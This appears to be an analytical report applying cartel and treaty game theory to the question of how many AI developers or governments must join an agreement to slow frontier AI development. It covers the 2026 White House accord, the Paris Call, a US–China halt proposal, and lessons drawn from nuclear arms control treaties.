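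The penalty for cheating would have to be larger in an industry with more firms. With price competition, a joint profit of 100 per period and a discount factor of 0.75, cheating is worth 100 to a firm, however many firms there are. Keeping the agreement is worth 200 to each of two firms, so they need no penalty. It is worth 80 to each of five firms and 40 to each of ten, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 20 with five firms and 60 with ten. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fines would have to exceed 40 and 120, respectively.

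## How many developers must join for an agreement to work?

A slowdown doesn't need every developer, but it needs enough of them to make restraint worthwhile, and each participant must prefer staying to leaving. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed a test for this in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), a study of cartels that include only some of the firms in a market. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Environmental economists later applied this test to treaties, because no court can hold governments or cartel members to their promises.

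In the five-developer game where efforts add up, a developer that restrains itself gives up 1, and every developer gains 0.4. Suppose the members of a group restrain themselves only if this makes them better off together. The group then needs at least three members, because with only two, each would give up 1 and gain 0.8. The table shows what each developer gets for different group sizes.

| Members | Each member | Each outsider | A member that leaves |
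|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 1.6 |

Three is the only group size at which members restrain themselves and no developer wants to join or leave. In a group of four or five, a member gains by leaving because enough developers remain for the others to continue. In a group of three, a member does not gain by leaving because the other two would then stop restraining themselves. An outsider would not join the three because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

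The group of three is stable only because the other two members would abandon the agreement if one left. If they would continue at a loss, the third could leave and get 0.8 instead of 0.2. Each outsider also gains six times as much as a member, so every developer would prefer that three others form the group, and the theory doesn't predict which three will.

With ten developers, the stable group still has three members, but it achieves 30 percent of the total gain possible if all restrained (9 of 30), compared with 60 percent (3 of 5) when there are five developers. If safety depends instead on the share of developers who restrain, the critical mass among ten is six, and the stable group also has six members and again achieves 60 percent of the possible gain.

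These results assume that a developer deciding whether to leave ignores the possibility that others would follow. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis, in *International Environmental Agreements—The Role of Foresight* (2018), studied countries that take this into account, and found that much larger agreements could be stable. In the game with ten developers, each member of a group of six gets 1.4. If one left, the remaining five would not be stable, and two more would leave, leaving three. The first to leave would then get only 1.2, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a group of nine is also stable, and it achieves 90 percent of the possible gain. But this helps only if developers believe that one departure would lead to others, and with just five developers the largest stable group is still three.

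### Large agreements that achieve little

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that many countries will sign a self-enforcing agreement only when full cooperation would leave them little better off than no cooperation. In one version of his model, no more than three countries join, however many share the problem.

The five-developer game gives a similar result if the benefit of each act of restraint varies and the sacrifice stays at 1.

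| Benefit to each developer from one act of restraint | Size of stable group | Total gain if all five restrained | Part of that gain the stable group misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

When restraint is barely worthwhile, an agreement needs all five developers, so it ends if any of them leaves. When restraint is very valuable, two developers gain by restraining even if the other three do not. Knowing this, the other three have less reason to join. Greater danger therefore makes a small agreement easier to start and a large one harder to complete, as long as safety depends on the developers' combined efforts. This doesn't hold if safety depends on the least careful developer, because then no group smaller than five achieves anything.

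Barrett also considered countries that deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector by ending their own restraint. Such threats work only if the others would carry them out. Suppose one of ten developers defects. The other nine still get 2.6 each if they keep restraining themselves, and nothing if they all punish it by racing. They would be tempted to forgive because a large agreement is still valuable to them after one defection.

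### Paying outsiders to join

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), showed that members of an agreement can use some of their gains to pay others to join. In the five-developer game, a fourth member loses 0.6 by joining but raises the payoff of each of the first three by 0.4, or 1.2 in total. If each of the three pays it 0.25, the newcomer ends with 1.35 instead of the 1.2 it would get by staying out, and each original member ends with 0.35 instead of 0.2.

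Everyone gains, but the enlarged group is not stable, because any of the original three could leave, stop paying and collect 1.2 while the others continued. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore concluded that payments enlarge a group only if some members commit themselves to staying. The committed members also end up worse off than the ones they pay, which gives every developer a reason to hold out for an offer.

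Compensation for an AI developer might include chips, access to a leader's models or a share of future profits. A company that compensated a rival for slowing down would struggle to defend the deal under antitrust law. Governments have more freedom to make such offers. A state that is behind is more willing to pause if it expects a share of the benefits, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### When a few developers pose most of the danger

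An agreement among unequal developers can work with few members if those members account for most of the danger. Suppose two of the five developers account for 80 percent of the danger, split equally between them. Each of the five still gives up 1 by restraining, and full restraint still brings each a benefit of 2. Restraint by either of the two then gives every developer a benefit of 0.8, while restraint by any one of the other three gives every developer only 0.13.

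The two large developers can now form a worthwhile group on their own and gain 0.6 each. Neither would leave, because the other would then stop restraining itself. The three small developers could not form such a group, because their combined restraint would add only 0.4 to each developer's safety, less than each of them would give up. If they joined the two large developers, the total gain across all five would fall from 6 to 5, because the small developers would give up more than their restraint is worth to all five combined.

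The number of signatures on an agreement is therefore a poor guide to its value. But if an agreement relies on two members, either can end it, and it keeps working only if the small developers outside it stay small. If a small developer catches up while the leaders hold back, its share of the danger rises, and the agreement covers less than the original 80 percent.

### Participation thresholds

A treaty can reduce free riding with a participation threshold, a clause that makes it binding only once a stated number or set of parties has joined. If all five developers must join, each knows that its refusal would leave everyone with 0, whereas signing brings it 1, so all five have a reason to sign.

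The threat behind such a clause may not be credible. If four developers have signed and the fifth refuses, the four would get 0.6 each by restraining anyway, so the fifth can hope that they will drop the clause and let it collect 1.6. A high threshold also gives a veto to any developer that would refuse on any terms. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being such a developer, all five sign only 59 percent of the time. A threshold of four out of five would be reached 92 percent of the time, but it could allow one free rider. The nuclear test-ban treaty has been blocked by such vetoes, because it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it.

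Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined and those countries account for a set share of the problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 parties that together used two-thirds of those chemicals. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold for computing power, but the concentration of chips would make the figure hard to choose. RAND estimates that the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone and that all countries except China together have 88 percent of computing power, so China's participation would be necessary only if the threshold were above 88 percent.

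### Penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate change. Club members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world and found that without penalties, the only stable groups did almost nothing to cut emissions. With small tariffs, large groups were stable and cut emissions a lot, but keeping countries in became harder as the required carbon price rose.

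In the five-developer game, a developer loses 0.6 by joining a group that is already large enough to restrain itself. A penalty above 0.6 for staying out would therefore make full membership stable. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because a country can gain by imposing a modest one, which gives outsiders reason to believe the threat. In Friedman's cartel model, the punishment is a return to all-out competition, which brings no such gain to those who impose it.

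For AI, the closest equivalents to a tariff are refusing to sell outsiders advanced chips, rent them computing power or let their products into members' markets. Whether these penalties would persuade outsiders to join depends on what they expect to gain by staying out. A country that agrees with Bessent that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead would accept almost any penalty to keep competing. A company that sells ordinary AI products would have much more to fear from losing its customers.

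### A threshold nobody can locate

Members of an agreement would not need penalties if they knew exactly how much restraint would prevent a disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips were worth 10 cents each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each student in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. Students could exchange non-binding pledges before they chose.

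To reach 150, each member had to contribute 15 chips, worth €6. If the other nine did so, a tenth member who kept one more expensive chip would save €1 but lose €15. Each member was therefore better off contributing its 15 chips if the others did, and most groups reached the threshold. Groups did about as well when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

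In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the players learned it only after contributing. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the player who gave the chip, or 20 cents with the usual 5-cent payment, while keeping an expensive chip was worth €1. The same contribution was worth €2 to the whole group. The uncertainty turned the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. Most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, so they were certain to suffer the loss.

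Barrett and Dannenberg found in a 2014 follow-up that groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. The arithmetic above implies that a player gains from giving an expensive chip if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Groups studied by Carlsson and colleagues had a 50 percent chance of success with an uncertain total, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable even with less knowledge. But the players in all these experiments at least knew the range.

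AI developers do not know the range, because no experiment has established at what level of capability humans would lose control of an AI system, or how much a slower pace would help. A developer can therefore always tell itself that one more month at full speed adds very little danger, and it may be right. A legal limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, makes clear what developers have agreed to, but it doesn't give them the same incentive as a known danger, because a model just above the cap is hardly riskier than one just below it. Tests that narrowed the uncertainty would do more to make an agreement self-enforcing, although a test that showed the danger was far away would give developers a reason to speed up.

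### The White House accord

The most widely supported American agreement on AI safety so far does not limit the pace of development. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

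The two-page accord describes four layers of oversight. It says companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should oversee the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

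These measures count as restraint because they cost something, but probably not much for companies of this size. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of them. Barrett's theory would lead us to expect this kind of agreement from a large group with no means of enforcement. Under the terms, as Basu (2026) summarizes them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

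The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that it lets companies decide how much oversight they will have (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

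The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which gives none of them a claim on the others. If Meta dismissed its auditor, the accord would give OpenAI no right to complain and no agreed way to respond. Because the accord is not a law, it also cannot exempt their regular meetings from antitrust law if the companies began to discuss the pace of development there.

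Even so, the membership is close to what a slowdown would need. The accord includes the three leading developers and two of their main American competitors. If these five held back together, they would probably be a critical mass for limiting dangers that only the most capable models pose, at least until a Chinese developer caught up. They would be less effective against harms that grow as AI is used more, because customers could turn to Chinese or open-weight models. Nvidia also builds some AI models, but it could matter more as the leading seller of AI chips. It could penalize a developer that broke the agreement by refusing to supply it, although the accord doesn't give Nvidia that role.

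Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. It could become one if regular meetings and outside auditors made it easier to agree on a common limit later and check that companies kept to it.

### The Paris Call

Governments joined the second agreement, but fewer of the leading developers did. On November 9, 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. They produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

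The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The list published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

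The table shows which developers signed each agreement, using the later list for the Paris Call.

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | No | No |

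The other companies on the Paris list are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. Cohere's chief executive has objected to rules written by a few powerful labs. The company's signature is consistent with that objection, since governments and smaller developers took part in Paris.

Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could argue that it already does enough. They must comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, which adds little for an American developer as long as Washington sets none. Governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents, publish evaluation results in a standard format and work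 on a common framework for judging risk. Governments also promised to give whistleblowers safe ways to report concerns.

In the Paris Call, developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This is the closest the Call comes to restraint, but the agreement sets no shared limit on risk that would determine when developers must use these mechanisms. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call toothless.

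Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers that signed, would probably not be a critical mass, because Google could pass them within a few months if they slowed down on these terms. The two might be enough if they posed most of the danger, as the two large developers do in the unequal example, but estimates of the companies' leads give little reason to think Google is that far behind. The nine governments cannot easily make up for Google's absence. None of the top three companies is based in their countries, although Britain has some influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

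The Call could still help a later agreement. Common tests and published results would give developers a better idea of where the danger lies, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation is much easier when the parties know this precisely. Shared incident reports might help in the same way, provided companies outside the agreement also reported theirs.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

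A much stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

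They treat this as a weakest-link problem, in which a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would therefore be enough for a delay but not for a permanent halt, and they would have to use the delay to bring in every other country.

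Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could attract the others with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that still refused. This combines Carraro and Siniscalco's payments with Nordhaus's penalties. Conditions are more favorable than in climate policy because the United States and China have nearly nine-tenths of the computing power by RAND's count, and a country without advanced chips has few substitutes for them.

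The proposed agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because these could make a model trained within the limits dangerous.

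Inspectors would enforce these rules by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level. They would pass the lower limit in about a week, so a small hidden cluster could train models that require approval, though not ones near the frontier.

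An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the coalition can adapt quickly. Levenstein and Suslow found the same advantage in cartels with an organization able to revise their terms. Each superpower would know that if it left, the other would probably resume development. Provided that inspectors can detect a secret project, this gives both a reason to stay, as in the group of three in the five-developer game.

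The obstacle is getting the United States and China to agree first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that their plan would give up the American lead. The United States would therefore lose more than China by joining, but it would also have more to offer in exchange for China's compliance. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

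### Starting from middle powers

Some plans begin with countries that have no leading developer. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes that such countries start a coalition without either superpower and use it to put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join. The founding countries cannot reach a critical mass through their own restraint because, like the three small developers in the unequal example, they have too little dangerous development to give up.

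Their influence would have to come from penalties, and a few of them control things that the leading developers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. Both signed the Paris Call. If they refused to supply chipmakers that served an unrestrained developer, the leading companies could eventually run short of new chips, though they would keep the ones they already had. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington has some control over where they are exported. Such a penalty would work best if one superpower helped impose it on the other, and worst if it were aimed at both.

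Another plan for middle powers is to build AI together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several universities and institutes, for countries to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent. It is meant to protect their sovereignty, economies and security while a few developers hold most of the capability. A successful project would give its members a frontier system whose development they could choose to slow, which would strengthen their position in any negotiation. It would also add one more developer that would have to agree to a general slowdown.

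## What does nuclear arms control show about two parties and many?

Since 1922 rival states have repeatedly agreed to limit weapons they could have built. Two nuclear powers of similar strength maintained such agreements for about half a century, while a third that was far behind refused to join. Some treaties among many unequal states have also lasted, partly because most members had to give up little.

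| Treaty | Parties | Main limit | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5, unequal | Battleship tonnage in fixed ratios | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190, in two classes | No nuclear weapons except for five states | Since 1970 | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement | 2 | Freeze on missile launchers | 1972–1977 | Expired |
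| ABM Treaty | 2 | Few defences against missiles | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 2 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew |
| START | 2, later 5 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | 2 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 2011–2026 | Expired |
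| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states must ratify | No nuclear explosions | Never | Not yet in force |

The number of parties does not predict how long these treaties lasted. The treaty with the most members has lasted longest, and the two-party treaties lasted between 5 and 31 years. Eight cases are too few for statistics, so states' reasons for accepting the limits and later abandoning them are more informative.

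### Two nearly equal powers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles) at about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Many senators disliked the difference, and Congress asked that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The main treaties that followed set equal limits.

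Equal limits are easy to accept when the parties start out close together. If one side has 2,200 missiles and the other 2,000, a limit of 1,800 requires the first to give up 18 percent and the second 10 percent. If one has 4,000 and the other 600, no simple formula suits both. A limit of 600 would cut the larger side's missiles by 85 percent and the smaller side's not at all. A limit of 4,000 would let the smaller side grow almost sevenfold. If both gave up a quarter, they would have 3,000 and 450, and the smaller side would have promised to stay far behind.

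Both superpowers could also accept a limit because each had enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Once a country has that ability, another hundred missiles add little to its security.

The second agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, protected this ability. A country with good defences might think it could strike first and then stop its enemy's remaining missiles, so the enemy would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side only two defended sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, largely to build defences against smaller states that had never belonged to the treaty, such as North Korea and Iran.

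The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that two parties with unequal arsenals can agree to equal limits. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but in return the United States removed missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads.

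The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 gained new parties after the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1992 all four accepted the treaty's obligations, and all but Russia promised to give up their nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory but no control over the launch codes, held out for compensation. It received reactor fuel, money and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. By the end of 1996 only Russia still had Soviet warheads.

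Compensation succeeded here in getting extra parties to give up a capability. But Russia later broke its promise to Ukraine by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022, and Ukraine could not take its weapons back. A small AI developer that gave up its chips in exchange for a share of future profits would likewise depend on its partners to keep their promise.

### After New START

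New START, signed in 2010, was the last in this line of treaties, which largely prevented an unrestrained nuclear build-up by the two countries, according to *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (Benson, 2026). Each side could make 18 inspections a year and received regular data on the other's forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

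In September 2025 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, proposed that Russia and the United States informally observe New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

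Russia's policy resembles the strategy in Friedman's cartel model, in which each firm complies until another does not. However, each side now finds it harder to tell whether the other is complying. The treaty's data exchanges have ended, so the public now relies on outside estimates (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Both governments still have spy satellites, which can show silos but not how many warheads a missile carries.

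Talks on a replacement for New START had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads in the coming years, according to its yearbook summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do so faster. By contrast, CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues that the treaty's end need not start an arms race or lead to a massive American build-up. Nothing published by November contradicts this argument, but ten months is a short time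 in which to judge it, because nuclear forces take years to build.

American officials let New START lapse partly because the treaty had never included China. The day before it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Trump, however, had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

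### A third power that is behind

China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, by SIPRI's estimate, and is adding to them faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has around 4,400 usable warheads. The United States had 3,748 at its last official count, in 2023, according to *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026). Lewis expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has.

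China gives this difference as its reason for refusing to negotiate. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China's forces are on a "totally different scale", according to the news site SpaceWar. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join disarmament talks at this stage. He said the two largest powers had a special responsibility to cut first, Liang reports. An equal limit at China's present level would require the United States to give up 83 percent of its warheads and Russia 86 percent. Under a freeze, China would have to accept permanent inferiority just as it is catching up.

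China's position also weakened the INF Treaty, which barred the United States and Russia from having land-based missiles of certain ranges. China had never joined, and in 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty. Russia similarly objected that its neighbours could have missiles that it could not. In 2007 it joined the United States in inviting every country to give up such missiles, but no country with a large force of them accepted.

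The United States gave Russia's deployment of a banned cruise missile as its legal reason for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Chinese missiles did not cause that violation, which Washington had first alleged publicly in 2014, but they gave Washington less reason to save the treaty because American commanders wanted missiles of their own in Asia. An agreement between two parties can therefore weaken when a third is free to build what it bans, as one party looks for ways around it and the other stops minding if it ends.

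Whether China is far behind depends on what one counts. Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the former New START limit. Lewis's launcher figures below are from 2022 for the United States and Russia and from 2025 for China.

| Measure | United States | Russia | China | China as a share of the United States |
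|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 620 | 17% |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | About 492 | 75% |

By the second measure, the three are close enough for an equal limit that would not require any of them to dismantle anything. China would stay within the limit even if it put a missile in every launcher, which would bring its total to about 642. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, so Lewis thinks the promise would need no inspections. It would not stop China from building more warheads, and the three would have to agree on how to treat empty silos and a Chinese bomber that does not fit neatly into the old rules. Lewis proposes it as a way to gain time for talks.

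In 2009, when START was about to expire, Russia refused a similar American proposal for a political pledge, partly because only a ratified treaty could allow foreign inspectors into the country. A limit that satellites can check avoids this problem because it doesn't require inspectors.

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lewis notes that the dialogue is the only new part of their statement, because the three countries had signed much the same one with Britain and France in 2022.

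### Are three rivals less stable than two?

In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued that China's build-up would make nuclear deterrence less stable. Two rivals can match each other, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If the United States decided to match Russia's 4,400 warheads and China's 620, it would need 5,020. Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China, and the United States would need 6,260 in response. Even if China built nothing more, each country would need 620 more warheads than the other's last total. Krepinevich also warned that a war between two of the powers could leave the third dominant, which makes everyone's plans harder to predict.

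Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter replied in the same magazine in 2023 that the United States could deter both rivals with the forces it had. A country that only needs to retaliate does not have to match its rivals' arsenals. Suppose it wants to be able to hit each rival with 200 warheads and has 800 on submarines that nobody can find. Adding a second rival raises the requirement from 200 warheads to 400, which the country already meets. The size of the rivals' arsenals makes no difference because they cannot hit the submarines.

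The two sides disagree mainly about what the weapons are for. A country that plans to destroy enemy missiles before launch needs more warheads whenever an enemy builds more silos. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, it would need 200 more warheads for 100 new Chinese silos. Krepinevich's spiral occurs when countries pursue goals like this or want parity for its own sake. If all three powers wanted only to be able to retaliate, they would have no reason to start the spiral.

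American policy contains both views. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and think two-party treaties will be inadequate then. FDD's *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026) welcomed the chance to strengthen American forces against Russia and China. But in August officials described a strategy review that may put less weight on destroying enemy missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That change would remove much of the argument for a larger long-range force, although the review also gives short-range nuclear weapons a bigger role, which brings its own dangers.

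Krepinevich also counts the other two powers as a bloc. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons researcher, told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia's leadership likes the Chinese build-up because it helps Russia against the United States, but that in the long run Russia fears becoming number three. If Russia came to see China mainly as a rival, the United States would have less reason to match both.

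The pessimistic view fits AI better than it fits nuclear weapons. A developer that wants to finish first can never settle for a given level of capability, since any rival's progress threatens its position. Rendall and colleagues observe in their article on the dangers of an AI race that at most one party can win. A developer that only wants AI good enough to defend itself or run its business could stop worrying about the others once it had built such a system.

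### Many unequal parties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear case of powers agreeing to unequal limits. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five also agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan's navy was also taking about a third of the national budget. Its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, reasoned that the United States could build far more ships than Japan in an open race, so a fixed ratio protected Japan from falling further behind. American code-breakers were reading Japan's instructions, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would accept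 60 percent, an advantage that rivals rarely have.

A power that is behind can therefore accept an inferior limit if it expects to do worse without one. By the 1930s Japan's naval leaders no longer saw the ratio this way. They demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that Japan would leave the treaty two years later. China's nuclear position today resembles Japan's in 1934 more than in 1922, because its leaders can expect to do better without a limit than under any ratio they might be offered.

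The naval powers also shifted their rivalry to building cruisers just under the limit of 10,000 tons, because the treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, restricted the number too, but a dispute between the two smallest of the five parties, France and Italy, kept both out of its main limits. Italy wanted parity with France, and France refused.

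The Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. All others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In exchange, the five promised to help the others with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but American military protection and pressure also persuaded countries such as South Korea to give up their programs.

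Four holdouts have not made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty pointless for other states, because each new nuclear power adds to the danger without cancelling the benefit of the others' restraint. Holdouts had a much stronger effect on their immediate neighbours. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan stepped up its own program, and both countries tested weapons in 1998. Similarly, a single AI developer that refused to slow down might change little for most companies but make restraint impossible for its closest competitor.

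The bargain between the two classes is under strain. SIPRI reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and SIPRI's director called this a blow to the promise of disarmament by the nuclear states. All five of those states are adding to their arsenals, though only China is doing so significantly, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

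A similar division for AI would let today's leaders keep building frontier models and forbid everyone else to start. Most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb and no firm plan to build one. AI is a commercial product that many governments and companies want to build, so those excluded would give up more than those countries did and would presumably demand more in return.

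The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to bind all states equally. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. By 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

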